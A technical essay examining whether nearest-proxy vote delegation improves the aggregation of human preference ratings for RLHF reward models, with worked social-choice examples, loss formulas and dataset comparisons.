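# Delegating rater votes to proxies when few raters are active: does it improve the aggregation of human feedback?

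## How human ratings train a reward model, and what changes when few raters take part

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shapes how a language model behaves after its initial training on text. Developers show people, called raters or annotators, pairs of answers to the same request and record which answer each person prefers. They then fit a scoring function to those choices and train the language model to produce answers that score well. Published datasets draw on anywhere from under a hundred raters to several thousand. Nearly everyone who uses the finished system or is affected by it has supplied no ratings.

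Voting theorists have long studied elections in which most people do not vote. One of their remedies is proxy voting, in which a person who does not vote delegates their vote to someone who does, and that person's ballot then counts for more. In RLHF, this would give extra weight to raters whose views many absent people share. The effect of the extra weight would depend on how training combines the raters' choices.

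### From a label to a trained model

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps. People compare outputs, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

A reward model is trained on preference labels, each of which records that one rater preferred one answer to another for a given prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives "I'm struggling with a loss" as an example of a prompt on which people plausibly differ. Answer A offers comfort through the user's faith, while answer B is secular and points out that healing takes time. Suppose three raters see the pair and two choose A.

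A reward model is a function r that gives every prompt and answer a single number. To connect numbers with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When answers A and B have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to choose either, and when A's score is much higher, the rater will almost certainly choose A. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the sum over all labels of ln(1 + exp(−(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer))).

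If d is the gap r(A) − r(B), the Bradley–Terry loss for the three raters is 2·ln(1 + exp(−d)) + ln(1 + exp(d)). The loss is about 2.08 at d = 0 and falls to its minimum, about 1.91, where the predicted chance of choosing A equals the observed share of two thirds. This requires exp(d) = 2, so the fitted gap is ln 2, or about 0.69. Only the gap is meaningful, because adding the same constant to both scores changes no prediction. If one of the two raters who chose A had chosen B instead, the gap would have been −0.69 and the model would have favoured B.

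The language model then trains against these scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective, which rewards a high expected score and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model's earlier behaviour. A higher value of the parameter β weakens the penalty. In the ideal case, the trained model produces each answer with a probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β × score). If A and B were equally likely before training, β = 1 makes A twice as likely as B, which matches the raters' split. With β = 5 the odds become 2⁵ to 1, so A appears about 97 per cent of the time even though a third of the raters preferred B. Halpern and colleagues point out that errors that look small in the reward model can grow in this way. The same is true of errors that come from asking three unrepresentative raters.

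### Why fitting scores amounts to holding a vote

Engineers usually treat the Bradley–Terry fit as measurement. They assume that each answer has one true quality, that raters perceive it imperfectly, and that more labels average out their mistakes. This works for a question with a right answer, but less well for the grieving user, because the third rater may have made no mistake and may simply want something different. When raters truly disagree, the two-thirds share is a vote count, and the fitting procedure is a voting rule even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

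An answer's Borda score is the share of the population that prefers it to a rival answer, averaged over randomly drawn rivals. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that in RLHF, a reward model ranks answers exactly by Borda score if it is fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs and can give each answer any score. The result has much older roots in statistics.

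The proof starts with a slight increase in one answer's score, which changes the Bradley–Terry loss in proportion to the difference between the answer's average predicted chance of winning and its average actual share of wins. At the minimum, that difference must be zero for every answer, so each answer's average predicted chance equals its Borda score. (An answer paired with itself counts as a tie.) The average predicted chance against a fixed set of rivals rises whenever the answer's own score rises. A higher Borda score therefore requires a higher fitted score, and the two orders coincide.

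An example from Conitzer and colleagues shows that the choice of voting rule can change which option wins. Twenty-three people rank three options from best to worst. Four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Option C wins 15 of 23 votes against A and 10 of 23 against B, an average of 54 per cent. B averages 52 per cent and A 43 per cent. Borda, and hence an idealised reward model, puts C first. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and recounts, puts A first. A third method, ranked pairs, puts B first.

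Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before fitting and discard the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues note that this step replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which counts how many pairwise contests an answer wins. This changes the outcome in the example, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each answer wins one contest, so all three tie under the Copeland rule.

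Participation can change it too. If the four people who rank C, A, B never take part, B leads among the remaining 19 with an average of 63 per cent and C drops to 45, although nobody has changed their mind. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic case, a college-admissions assistant whose raters come mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, the American aid programme for poorer students, so training on their labels teaches the assistant to mention the grants less. This benefits the majority slightly and harms low-income students severely, but a pairwise label doesn't record how much a choice matters to the person making it.

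The Borda theorem relies on strong assumptions. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies public leaderboards that rank AI models by the same Bradley–Terry fit, assumes that every pair receives the same number of votes. Training data rarely have that balance. With unequal counts, the fit matches predicted to actual wins only over the pairs that raters saw, so its ranking may differ from the Borda order. Real reward models also cannot score each answer freely, because one set of parameters has to score everything. Halpern and colleagues review a theorem showing that when scores are linear in fixed features of the text, the fitted model can rank one of two answers higher even when every rater prefers the other. Borda is therefore only an approximate description of what reward-model training does to disagreement, though it is the best short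 one available.

### Three kinds of scarcity

"Too little human feedback" can mean that few people rate, that each person labels few items, or that each item receives few labels. When few people rate, or when those who do are unlike the rest, sampling error may make the result differ from what the whole population would have chosen. When each person labels few items, their labels reveal too little about their general views to tell whom they resemble. When an item receives only one label, it is impossible to see from the labels whether people disagree about it.

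The shortages do not always occur together in documented datasets. Zhang and colleagues compare their own collection, Community Alignment, with PRISM, a 2024 dataset built for diversity, and with HH, the "helpful" and "harmless" comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large collection from NVIDIA. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes one from OpenAI in which participants ranked four answers to each prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives figures for MultiPref, which used both experts and crowdworkers.

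| Dataset | Raters | Labels per rater | Raters per item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | about 1,470 (average) | 1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 (median) | 1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 (median) | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Zhang and colleagues |
| MultiPref | 227 | about 170 (average) | 4 | *ResponseRank* |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | over 6,400 | about 19 kept (average) | 3 to 5, of which 3 kept | Wang and colleagues |
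| CoVal | about 1,000 | rankings for up to 20 prompts | 16.7 (average) | Hitzig and colleagues |

The averages for HH, MultiPref and HelpSteer3-Preference are the published label totals divided by the published numbers of raters. HH has the smallest pool in the table and by far the most labels per person, enough in principle to model each rater's preferences in detail. However, outsiders cannot do this because the released data do not separate the labels by rater. PRISM has thirteen times as many raters as HH but far fewer comparisons from each, an average of 19. Those comparisons also concern prompts that no one else rated, which makes it hard to compare one rater with another.

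HelpSteer3-Preference has the largest pool, but Wang and colleagues treat disagreement as a defect. They keep the three labels that agree most with one another and drop the item if even those three are far apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. This may well be sensible for code, but for the grieving user's prompt it would remove the disagreement that a voting rule is meant to settle.

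Collecting several labels per item is still unusual. *ResponseRank* had four labels for every MultiPref comparison and discarded three at random to imitate typical RLHF data. At the other extreme, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports 25 labels for each of 500 answer pairs, but these pairs cover only 50 prompts.

Label noise, the difference between a rater's labels and that rater's actual preferences, adds to the difficulty in all three shortages. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study with 821 usable judgments from 87 people. Ten of them judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. If each label has the same independent chance of differing from the rater's settled preference, that figure implies a chance of 20 per cent. Ten people make a small sample, and judging how an assistant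 should use its memory of a user is a subtle task. Still, when two raters each label a pair once and disagree, the cause may be either different preferences or label noise.

### How preference modelling differs from an election

The theory of proxy voting was developed for elections and meetings. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists how training a reward model differs from holding an election. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an unlimited number of answers to an unlimited number of prompts. Theorists commonly assume that each voter ranks every candidate, but a rater sees only a small subset of the answers, and each answer reaches only a small subset of the raters. An election picks one or a few winners, whereas reward-model training must produce a function that can score answers nobody has seen.

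Halpern and colleagues describe three ways a reward model must generalise: from rated answers to new answers, from chosen prompts to new prompts, and from sampled raters to the wider population. Delegation directly affects only the last. Even if the raters were weighted perfectly, the reward model would still have to extrapolate to unfamiliar prompts.

Developers also have more influence over ratings than a returning officer has over an election, because they choose the prompts and their models write the candidate answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from each of 21 language models and found that in 60 to 80 per cent of cases, no answer in the set leaned towards traditional values, or none leaned towards what researchers call "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security. Raters who hold such values must then choose among answers they do not much like. Their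 labels will resemble everyone else's, so a method that looks for like-minded raters will wrongly match them with people who hold different values.

Developers also choose the raters. Wang and colleagues required relevant degrees for scientific items and work experience for programming ones. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the survey that led to CoVal, recruited about 1,000 English-reading people in 19 countries. The company acknowledges selection bias and that the pool is small relative to the world's population. Much of the mathematics of proxy voting, by contrast, assumes that active voters are drawn at random from the population they represent.

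### Positions, proxies and the target

*Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) supplies the standard model. Each person's position is a point in a space where distance measures disagreement. The space might be a line, such as a scale from 0 to 10 for how cautious an assistant should be, or the possible answers to a list of yes/no questions. A voting rule combines many positions into one. On a line, the two usual rules are the mean (the average position) and the median (the position with at least half the people at or below it and at least half at or above it). On yes/no questions, the rule is a separate majority vote on each question.

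Only n people, the active raters, supply labels. Everyone else is a follower. Under nearest-proxy delegation, each follower's vote goes to the active rater whose position is closest to the follower's own. An active rater who carries such votes is a proxy, and the proxy's follower weight is the share of the whole population whose votes the proxy carries.

The target is the result that the same rule would give if the whole population voted truthfully. Loss is the expected squared distance between the result and the target or, for yes/no questions, the expected number answered wrongly. This loss is separate from the Bradley–Terry loss that training minimises. The definition takes the rule as given. Cohensius and colleagues ask how close a small group comes to the population's median, but not whether a society should want the median.

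Suppose a population is spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10. Its mean and median are both 5, which is the target. Three raters are active, at 1, 2 and 6. If each has one vote, the median is 2 and the mean is 3. Now suppose everyone else delegates their vote to the nearest rater. People between 0 and 1.5 choose the first, those between 1.5 and 4 the second, and those above 4 the third, which gives the raters weights of 15, 25 and 60 per cent. The weighted median is 6 and the weighted mean is 4.25. Both are closer to 5 than before, because delegation shifts weight from the two raters near the low end to the one near the middle.

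Suppose the four absent people in the 23-ballot example, who rank the answers C, A, B, delegate in the same way to the closest participating voter, with distance measured as the number of pairs that two rankings order differently. Voters who rank A, C, B and voters who rank C, B, A are equally close. A and B tie for first place if the votes go to the A, C, B voters, and B wins if they go to the C, B, A voters. C, the target's winner, comes first in neither case. In both cases, the Borda averages of B and C move closer to their target values and A's moves further away, but the sum of the three squared errors falls by about 30 per cent. Delegation can therefore reduce the total error in the scores and still leave the wrong answer in first place, which matters for RLHF because a large β gives nearly all the probability to the top answer.

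### Delegate, decline to delegate, or estimate

The case for delegating votes rests on theorems and a political idea. Cohensius and colleagues prove that when votes are positions on a line, delegating to the nearest proxy never moves the median further from the target, and that under random sampling it brings the mean closer in expectation. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people affected by an AI system might delegate their feedback rights to others, who could delegate them in turn, as in liquid democracy.

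Opponents of delegation would keep the raters' votes equal and focus on recruiting a better sample. Conitzer and colleagues also mention this option, and point to the methods that organisers of citizens' assemblies use to make a small group mirror a country. The main worry about delegation is that it concentrates votes in too few hands. Cohensius and colleagues themselves found that on many independent yes/no questions it comes close to a "dictatorship of the best expert", with one proxy deciding nearly everything.

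Statisticians suggest instead predicting what the absent people would have said. Nearest-proxy delegation is a crude prediction, since it assumes that a follower would answer exactly as the closest rater did. A model can draw on many raters at once, or on other information about the followers. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn the answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries to a values survey into roughly 500,000 synthetic comparisons. These people had never rated an AI system's answer. Training on the comparisons brought models up to 27.7 per cent closer to the cultural profiles of five test countries than strong alternatives did. Because the tests measured fit to countries, they don't show whether any one of the 2,000 would have chosen the answer that the generated label attributes to them.

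## The case for delegation: median and mean opinions on a line

Economists proposed giving representatives one vote per follower long before reward models existed. Green-Armytage (2014), in *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting*, traces the idea to the last chapter of a 1967 book by Gordon Tullock. In Tullock's scheme, each citizen picks a representative, who casts one vote in the legislature for every citizen who picked them. Citizens could also pick themselves, watching the proceedings and voting from home. Miller (1969), in *A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process*, wanted citizens to vote directly on whichever laws they liked and leave the rest to a proxy, whom they could replace at any time. Miller expected home computers to make this practical.

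According to Green-Armytage, *Voting by proxy* (Alger, 2006) showed that if legislators hold fixed positions on a line and each voter picks one of them as a proxy, the legislature's decision comes as close to the median voter as those positions allow. How close that is depends on who the legislators are. Cohensius and colleagues made it possible to estimate this distance by drawing the representatives at random from the population, so that the expected error depends on how many there are.

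### The model and an example

Cohensius and colleagues model an infinitely large population spread along an interval, with higher density where more people hold similar positions. The n active raters are drawn independently at random from this population. Everyone else delegates to the nearest rater, which the model assumes takes no effort. Cohensius and colleagues took the idea of random selection from Mueller and colleagues, who in 1972 proposed filling a legislature by lot and thought it would need more than 1,000 members to work well. If delegation works, a much smaller legislature might be enough.

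Their example has four raters, at 1, 3, 6 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a population that covers the scale evenly. The target is 5 for both the mean and the median. The boundary between the followers of two neighbouring raters lies halfway between the two raters.

| Rater's position | Followers between | Weight (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 and 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 4.5 and 6.5 | 2 |
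| 7 | 6.5 and 10 | 3.5 |

With equal votes, the mean is 4.25. With follower weights, it is (2×1 + 2.5×3 + 2×6 + 3.5×7)/10 = 4.6, so the error falls from 0.75 to 0.4. The four raters have two middle positions, 3 and 6, and Cohensius and colleagues use the lower one in such cases, so the unweighted median is 3. The weighted median is 6, because the raters at 1 and 3 together have only 4.5 of the 10 votes, and adding the rater at 6 brings the total to 6.5. Weighting therefore reduces the median's error from 2 to 1.

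The rater at 6 decides the weighted median with only a fifth of the votes, even though the rater at 7 carries the most. Whether a rater decides the median depends on where they stand relative to the rest of the population.

### Why the weighted median does no worse

The weighted median is always the active position s closest to the population's median m. For any active rater below s, the halfway point between that rater and s cannot lie above m, because m would then be closer to that rater than to s. Everyone at or above m is therefore at least as close to s as to any lower active rater, so their votes go to s or to someone higher. At least half the population is at or above m, so the active raters at or above s hold at least half the votes. By the same argument in the other direction, the active raters at or below s also hold at least half, so s is the weighted median.

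The plain median is also one of the active positions, and no active position is closer to m than s is. Delegation therefore cannot move the median further from m. This is true regardless of the population's shape, the number of raters or how they became active. The result is much stronger than a claim about averages because it holds for every sample, including a badly skewed one.

This result depends on the tie-breaking convention. When the number of raters is even, many statisticians would average the two middle positions. In the example this gives 4.5, which is closer to 5 than the delegated result of 6. Under that convention, the guarantee for every sample holds only when the number of raters is odd. In an evenly spread population with more than two raters, delegation still gives a lower loss on average. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average loss for even n is n/((n+1)(n+2)) without delegation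 and 2/((n+1)(n+2)) with it.

The result assumes an infinite population for convenience, but Bielous and Meir (2023), in *Strategic Proxy Voting on the Line*, restate it for a finite population in which the raters also count as voters. Their smallest example has raters at −1 and 1.5 and a single follower at 0. The follower's vote goes to the rater at −1, who wins by two votes to one and is closer than the other rater to the overall median of 0.

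A result closer to the median can leave people worse off overall. One reason to want the median is that it minimises the sum of everyone's distances from the outcome, but Bielous and Meir point out that a good approximation to the median can do badly on that sum. Suppose seven people stand at 3, 4, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 10, and only those at 3 and 8 and one of the two at 10 are active. The median of the active raters is 8, which is 3 away from the median of all seven, 5. Under delegation, both people at 4 and the person at 5 give their votes to the rater at 3, who then holds four of the seven votes. The outcome moves to 3, which is only 2 away from the full median, but the sum of the seven distances rises from 20 to 23.

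### How quickly the median's error shrinks

Without delegation, the median of n random raters has a loss of about 1/(4n·f(m)²) in a symmetric population, where m is the population median and f(m) is the density there, so doubling the number of raters halves the loss. Cohensius and colleagues take this formula from Laplace. With delegation, the error is the distance from m to the nearest of the n raters. That distance typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n², and doubling the number of raters cuts it to a quarter.

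Cohensius and colleagues prove a bound of order 1/n² for symmetric populations and conjecture that it holds for all others. In their simulations, with 1,000 samples for each number of raters, skewed populations followed the same pattern. They do not prove the general case because their method computes a variance, and the outcome may also be biased when the population is skewed.

The restriction to symmetric populations is unnecessary. The loss is the expected squared distance from the target, which already includes any bias, and the error equals the distance to the nearest rater whatever the population's shape. Suppose each rater has a chance of at least cz of landing within a distance z of m, for every z up to some limit. The chance that all n raters land further away is then at most (1 − cz)ⁿ. The loss is therefore at most about 2/(c²n²), plus a remainder that vanishes exponentially fast.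 This proves the conjecture when the interval is bounded and the population's density does not fall to zero at its median.

By the same reasoning, if the density is smooth near the median, the loss with delegation approaches 1/(2n²·f(m)²). Laplace's formula divided by this is n/2, so delegation cuts the median's loss by about that factor in a large random sample. The density cancels, so the factor does not depend on whether opinion is bunched or widely spread.

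For a population spread evenly over [−1, 1] and odd n, the plain median has an exact loss of 1/(n+2) and the weighted median has an exact loss of 2/((n+1)(n+2)). With five raters, weighting reduces the loss from 0.143 to 0.048. With one rater, both losses are 1/3 because that rater decides the outcome either way. Cohensius and colleagues give a looser bound of 4/n² for the weighted median in this population, about twice the exact value when n is large. Among symmetric populations on this interval with a single peak, the even spread is the hardest case, because concentrating opinions near the middle makes it more likely that some rater is close to the median.

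The relative gain from delegation grows with n, but there is less error to remove. With five random raters, the typical error, measured as the square root of the loss, is 0.38 without delegation and 0.22 with it, on a scale two units wide. With 115 random raters, the number used for the HH dataset, the typical errors are 0.09 and 0.01. A random pool of that size already gives a good median without delegation. Delegation would matter more for a handful of raters, or for a larger pool that differs from the population.

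### Why the mean offers no guarantee

The mean lacks the median's protection because every rater's weight affects it. However, Cohensius and colleagues state a theorem that, for any two active raters from a symmetric, single-peaked population, the weighted mean is never further from the target than the plain mean.

Their proof covers only part of that claim. Suppose the population's centre is at 0 and the two raters are a distance L apart, with their midpoint x above 0. The plain mean is x. Everyone below x delegates to the lower rater, whose weight is therefore 1/2 + p, where p is the share of the population between 0 and x. The weighted mean is then x − pL. If the population is spread evenly over [−1, 1], p is x/2 and the weighted mean is x(1 − L/2). Since L is at most 2, this lies between 0 and x, so delegation helps.

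When opinion is tightly bunched, p can be so large that the correction overshoots. The published proof shows that the weighted mean is at most x but omits the check that it is at least −x, which can fail. Suppose 90 per cent of a population lies evenly between 4.5 and 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, with the rest spread thinly and evenly on both sides. The target is 5. Two raters at 2 and 9 have a plain mean of 5.5. The rater at 2 is slightly closer to the central group and receives 95 per cent of the votes, which lowers the weighted mean to 2.35. The error rises from 0.5 to 2.65.

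Such pairs make up only one in 200 random draws of two raters, because both raters must come from the outer tenth of the population and from opposite sides. Much more often, one rater is central and the other is not. The central rater then rightly receives most of the votes, so delegation still lowers the expected loss in this population. The two-rater theorem also holds without exception for any symmetric population whose density is never more than twice the uniform density, because pL then cannot exceed 2x.

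With three raters, delegation can make the estimate worse even when the population is evenly spread. Cohensius and colleagues place two raters at 1/4 and one at 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The plain mean is 1/2, which equals the population mean. With delegation, the midpoint between the two occupied positions is 5/8, so the pair at 1/4 share 5/8 of the votes and the rater at 1 carries 3/8. The weighted mean is 17/32, which is slightly too high. Follower weights depend only on which positions have a rater, so the second rater at 1/4 has no effect on the weighted mean, but the plain mean is correct here because it counts that rater.

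### The average gain for the mean

A weighted mean can do better or worse than an unweighted mean on any single sample, so the argument for it has to be about averages. The expected loss is easy to derive for an evenly spread population, and the result favors delegation more than the one Cohensius and colleagues reported.

Delegation in effect moves each person to the position of the nearest rater. Between two neighbouring raters, people in the lower half of the gap move down and people in the upper half move up by the same total amount, so the moves cancel. Only the two ends of the interval are left over. On [−1, 1], let a be the distance from the bottom of the interval to the lowest rater and b the distance from the highest rater to the top. A share a/2 of the population stands below the lowest rater and moves up by a/2 on average, which raises the mean by a²/4. The people above the highest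 rater lower it by b²/4. Hence

error of the weighted mean = (a² − b²)/4

On a scale of length 10, the denominator is 20. In the four-rater example, a is 1 and b is 3, so the error is −8/20, or −0.4, which matches the weighted mean of 4.6. The raters at 3 and 6 do not affect the error. Cohensius and colleagues attribute the benefit of proxies to central opinions gaining weight and outliers losing it, but they warn that this reasoning can fail. It fails for the mean of an evenly spread population, because the two outermost raters alone determine the result.

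The expected loss follows from the distribution of the two end gaps. Write a = 2u and b = 2v, so that the error is u² − v². For n independent draws, with D = (n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4), the expected values of u⁴ and v⁴ are each 24/D and the expected value of u²v² is 4/D. The loss is therefore 48/D − 8/D, or

loss of the weighted mean = 40/((n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4))

The plain mean has a loss of 1/(3n). With five raters, delegation reduces the loss from 0.067 to 0.013, and for large n the loss with delegation shrinks in proportion to 1/n⁴.

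This formula is a new calculation that corrects both published versions of the paper. The 2017 conference version gives a loss of about 8/n², but the weights in its proof add up to 2 instead of 1. The 2016 preprint has the right weights and gives an outcome of (s₁ + sₙ)/2 + (s₁² − sₙ²)/4, where s₁ and sₙ are the lowest and highest active positions. Substituting s₁ = a − 1 and sₙ = 1 − b turns this into (a² − b²)/4, as above, but the preprint's proof ends with a loss of about 2/n². Both published rates match the result of ignoring the squared terms, which cancel nearly all of the first term when the outermost raters are close to the ends.

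Work on numerical integration supports the faster rate. *On the Value of Function Evaluation Location Information in Monte Carlo Simulation* (DiCiccio and Glynn, 1992) estimates the average height of a smooth curve from its height at n random points. It weights each point by the length of the part of the interval closest to it, which is the same rule as nearest-proxy delegation. The typical error then falls in proportion to 1/n², compared with 1/√n under equal weights, so the squared error is of order 1/n⁴. *Trapezoidal Monte Carlo Integration* (Masry and Cambanis, 1990) finds the same order, with the same four factors in the denominator, for a related rule that adds the two ends of the interval as fixed points.

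| Raters (n) | Plain median | Weighted median | Plain mean | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.143 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.013 |
| 11 | 0.077 | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.0012 |
| 25 | 0.037 | 0.0028 | 0.013 | 0.00007 |

The table gives the expected loss for a population spread evenly over [−1, 1].

The n votes alone could not produce a loss this small. Cohensius and colleagues note that the best estimator for an evenly spread population is the midpoint between the lowest and highest votes, and its loss is 2/((n+1)(n+2)). The weighted mean does better because it also uses information from the followers. Each rater's weight is the number of people closest to that rater, so together the weights amount to a survey of the whole population in which each person chooses among n answers. Delegation looks powerful in these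 results largely because the model assumes this survey data is available without anyone having to collect it.

When opinions are spread unevenly, the moves between neighbouring raters no longer cancel exactly, because one half of each gap holds more people than the other. If the density is smooth, the amount left over in each gap shrinks with the cube of the gap's width, so the total stays small. Cohensius and colleagues simulated skewed, two-peaked and normal populations, and delegation substantially lowered the mean's average loss in these too.

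### When the raters come from one side

Any method looks better when the active voters are drawn at random, but real preference data seldom come from random draws. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this assumption matters in a simple vote, without delegation, on whether to replace the status quo. The goal is a rule that never overturns the status quo against the wishes of the true majority, but still allows the people who do vote to overturn it. If nobody casts fake votes and absence is random, such a rule exists for a large population, however many people stay away. If absence can follow any pattern, no such rule exists once half the population is missing. Turnout is often far below half. The paper cites a budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5 per cent of about 64,000 eligible people took part.

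Delegation can repair part of this damage. Suppose opinions are spread evenly over [−1, 1], but only people between 0 and 1 ever become raters, and there are a great many of them. The target is 0. With equal votes, both the median and the mean settle at 0.5, and recruiting more raters from the same half doesn't help. Under delegation, everyone below 0 passes their vote to the lowest rater, who is very close to 0, so the weighted median settles at 0. Half the weight is now near 0 and the other half has an average position of 0.5, so the weighted mean settles at 0.25, which is half its error with equal votes.

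The median recovers fully here only because the active raters' positions extend as far as the target. If raters come only from 0.2 upwards, the weighted median is 0.2, the lowest rater's position, and the weighted mean is 0.36. With equal votes, both would be 0.6. People at the low end are still better off than with equal votes, but their proxy disagrees with them considerably and votes on behalf of 60 per cent of the population.

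With delegation, therefore, a panel of raters mainly has to cover the range of opinion. It doesn't need to mirror the population's proportions, as it would with equal votes, because followers supply those proportions when they delegate. *Representative Proxy Voting* (Anshelevich, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2020) studies where to place the proxies, using a model in which candidates stand on a line from 0 to 1. Each voter delegates to the nearest proxy, who votes for the candidate closest to the proxy's own position. The aim is to place the proxies so that every voter's favourite candidate is within a chosen distance θ of the candidate their proxy supports.

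Anshelevich and colleagues prove that 3/2 times 1/θ proxies are enough, with 1/θ rounded up to a whole number, wherever the voters stand and however their views shift later. For θ = 0.1, that means 15 proxies, and some sets of candidates need at least 10. The guarantee extends to the election result under any rule that always elects a candidate who beats every other one head to head. Spacing the proxies equally does not always work, because one proxy's followers may then include supporters of two distant candidates.

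Fifteen randomly chosen raters do nearly as well as deliberately placed ones when the population is evenly spread. The chance that none of them is within 0.1 of the median is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5 per cent. Deliberate placement helps more when the people willing to rate all come from one part of the range, provided someone can find raters in the rest of it.

### What the guarantees require

All of these results assume that every absent person delegates correctly. If some followers fail to delegate for reasons unrelated to their views, little changes, because the remaining followers still represent the population. If the failure depends on their views, the benefit can disappear. In the one-sided case above, if only people above 0 delegate, the weighted median and weighted mean both return to 0.5. The outcome approximates the median or mean of the people whose votes are counted, either directly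 or through a proxy, so delegation replaces equal voting's need for representative raters with a need for representative followers.

This requirement might be easier to meet in AI training, since telling a developer roughly where you stand takes less time than labelling hundreds of answers. But the absent majority has supplied no labels, so a developer who assigns their votes without asking them still has to learn their positions some other way.

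The model also assumes that each rater's vote is exactly what that rater wants and that each follower can tell which rater is nearest. Green-Armytage drops both assumptions in a model of elections, where voters make mistakes when they translate their values into a vote on a complicated bill and when they judge where a potential representative stands. People who know less about the bill or the representative make larger mistakes. Followers may then choose a proxy who is not the nearest, and the proof for the median no longer applies.

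The remaining condition is that opinion lies on a single line. The proof for the median relies on order, because everyone above m has to pass s to reach a lower rater. In two dimensions there is no above or below, and no single rater need be the closest to the middle of opinion in every direction. Raters also cover a space of many dimensions much more thinly. Halving the typical distance between a follower and the nearest rater takes twice as many raters on a line and about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions.

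## The case against delegation: too much weight on a few proxies

Each preference label answers a yes/no question, so a person's position is their list of answers, and the distance between two people is the number of questions they answer differently. In this setting, delegation has no guarantee like the one it has for the median on a line. Cohensius and colleagues prove that as the number of questions grows, nearly all followers choose one of two proxies, and one of those two decides the outcome on every question.

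### How one rater comes to decide every question

In their model, each person has a disagreement rate, the chance that they disagree with the population's majority on any given question. Some people seldom disagree and others often do, but disagreeing on one question doesn't change a person's chance of disagreeing on the next.

If a follower has a disagreement rate of 0.3 and three raters have rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the follower is closest to the most conventional rater. The follower and a rater give different answers when exactly one of them departs from the majority. The chance of this is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34 per cent, for the first rater, 42 per cent for the second and 50 per cent for the third. The second rater departs from the majority as often as the follower does, but usually on different questions.

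A follower with rate f and a rater with rate r differ with probability f + r(1 − 2f). When f is below 0.5, this probability rises with r, so followers who usually side with the majority are all closest, on average, to the same rater, the one with the lowest rate. When f is above 0.5, the probability falls as r rises, so followers who usually oppose the majority are closest to the rater with the highest rate.

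A short list of questions can hide this pattern. Suppose the follower with rate 0.3 chooses between raters with rates of 0.1 and 0.2, whose chances of differing from the follower are 34 and 38 per cent. On 15 questions, the rater with rate 0.2 looks closer by chance about 38 per cent of the time, if ties count as half. On 500 questions, this happens about 4 per cent of the time. Cohensius and colleagues show that the chance of such a mistake shrinks exponentially as the number of questions grows.

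With enough questions, the population therefore splits into two blocks. If more than half of people have rates below 0.5, the most conventional rater holds more than half the votes and decides every question. Cohensius and colleagues call this rater the best expert, although the rater needs no expertise beyond agreeing with most people.

They assume that the larger block is the conventional one, and without that assumption delegation can do much worse. Suppose 45 per cent of people have a disagreement rate of 0.1, and the other 55 per cent have rates spread between 0.55 and 0.65. The majority's answer still has 62.5 per cent support on each question, so a large number of raters with equal votes would nearly always find it. Under delegation, the 55 per cent all choose the rater with the highest rate, who gets nearly 65 per cent of the questions wrong.

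### When the single rater does worse than a majority

Even in the favourable case, delegation replaces a vote among n people with one person's judgement. Whether this helps depends on how the best rater's judgement compares with the majority vote of all n.

Suppose disagreement rates are spread evenly between 0 and 0.66, so the average is 0.33. The dominant rater has the lowest of n random rates, and so gets 0.66/(n+1) of the questions wrong on average. With equal votes, the answer to a question is wrong when more than half the raters disagree with the majority. Each rater does so with probability 0.33, so the probability of a wrong answer is the upper tail of a binomial distribution. For odd numbers of raters, the expected shares of wrong answers are as follows.

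| Raters (n) | Equal votes | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 11.0% |
| 11 | 11.7% | 5.5% |
| 35 | 1.84% | 1.83% |
| 37 | 1.59% | 1.74% |
| 51 | 0.59% | 1.27% |

Delegation roughly halves the error with five or eleven raters, matches voting without delegation at 35, and does worse from 37 onwards. As the group grows, the quality of its best rater rises only slowly, while the chance that most of its raters depart from the majority on the same question falls exponentially.

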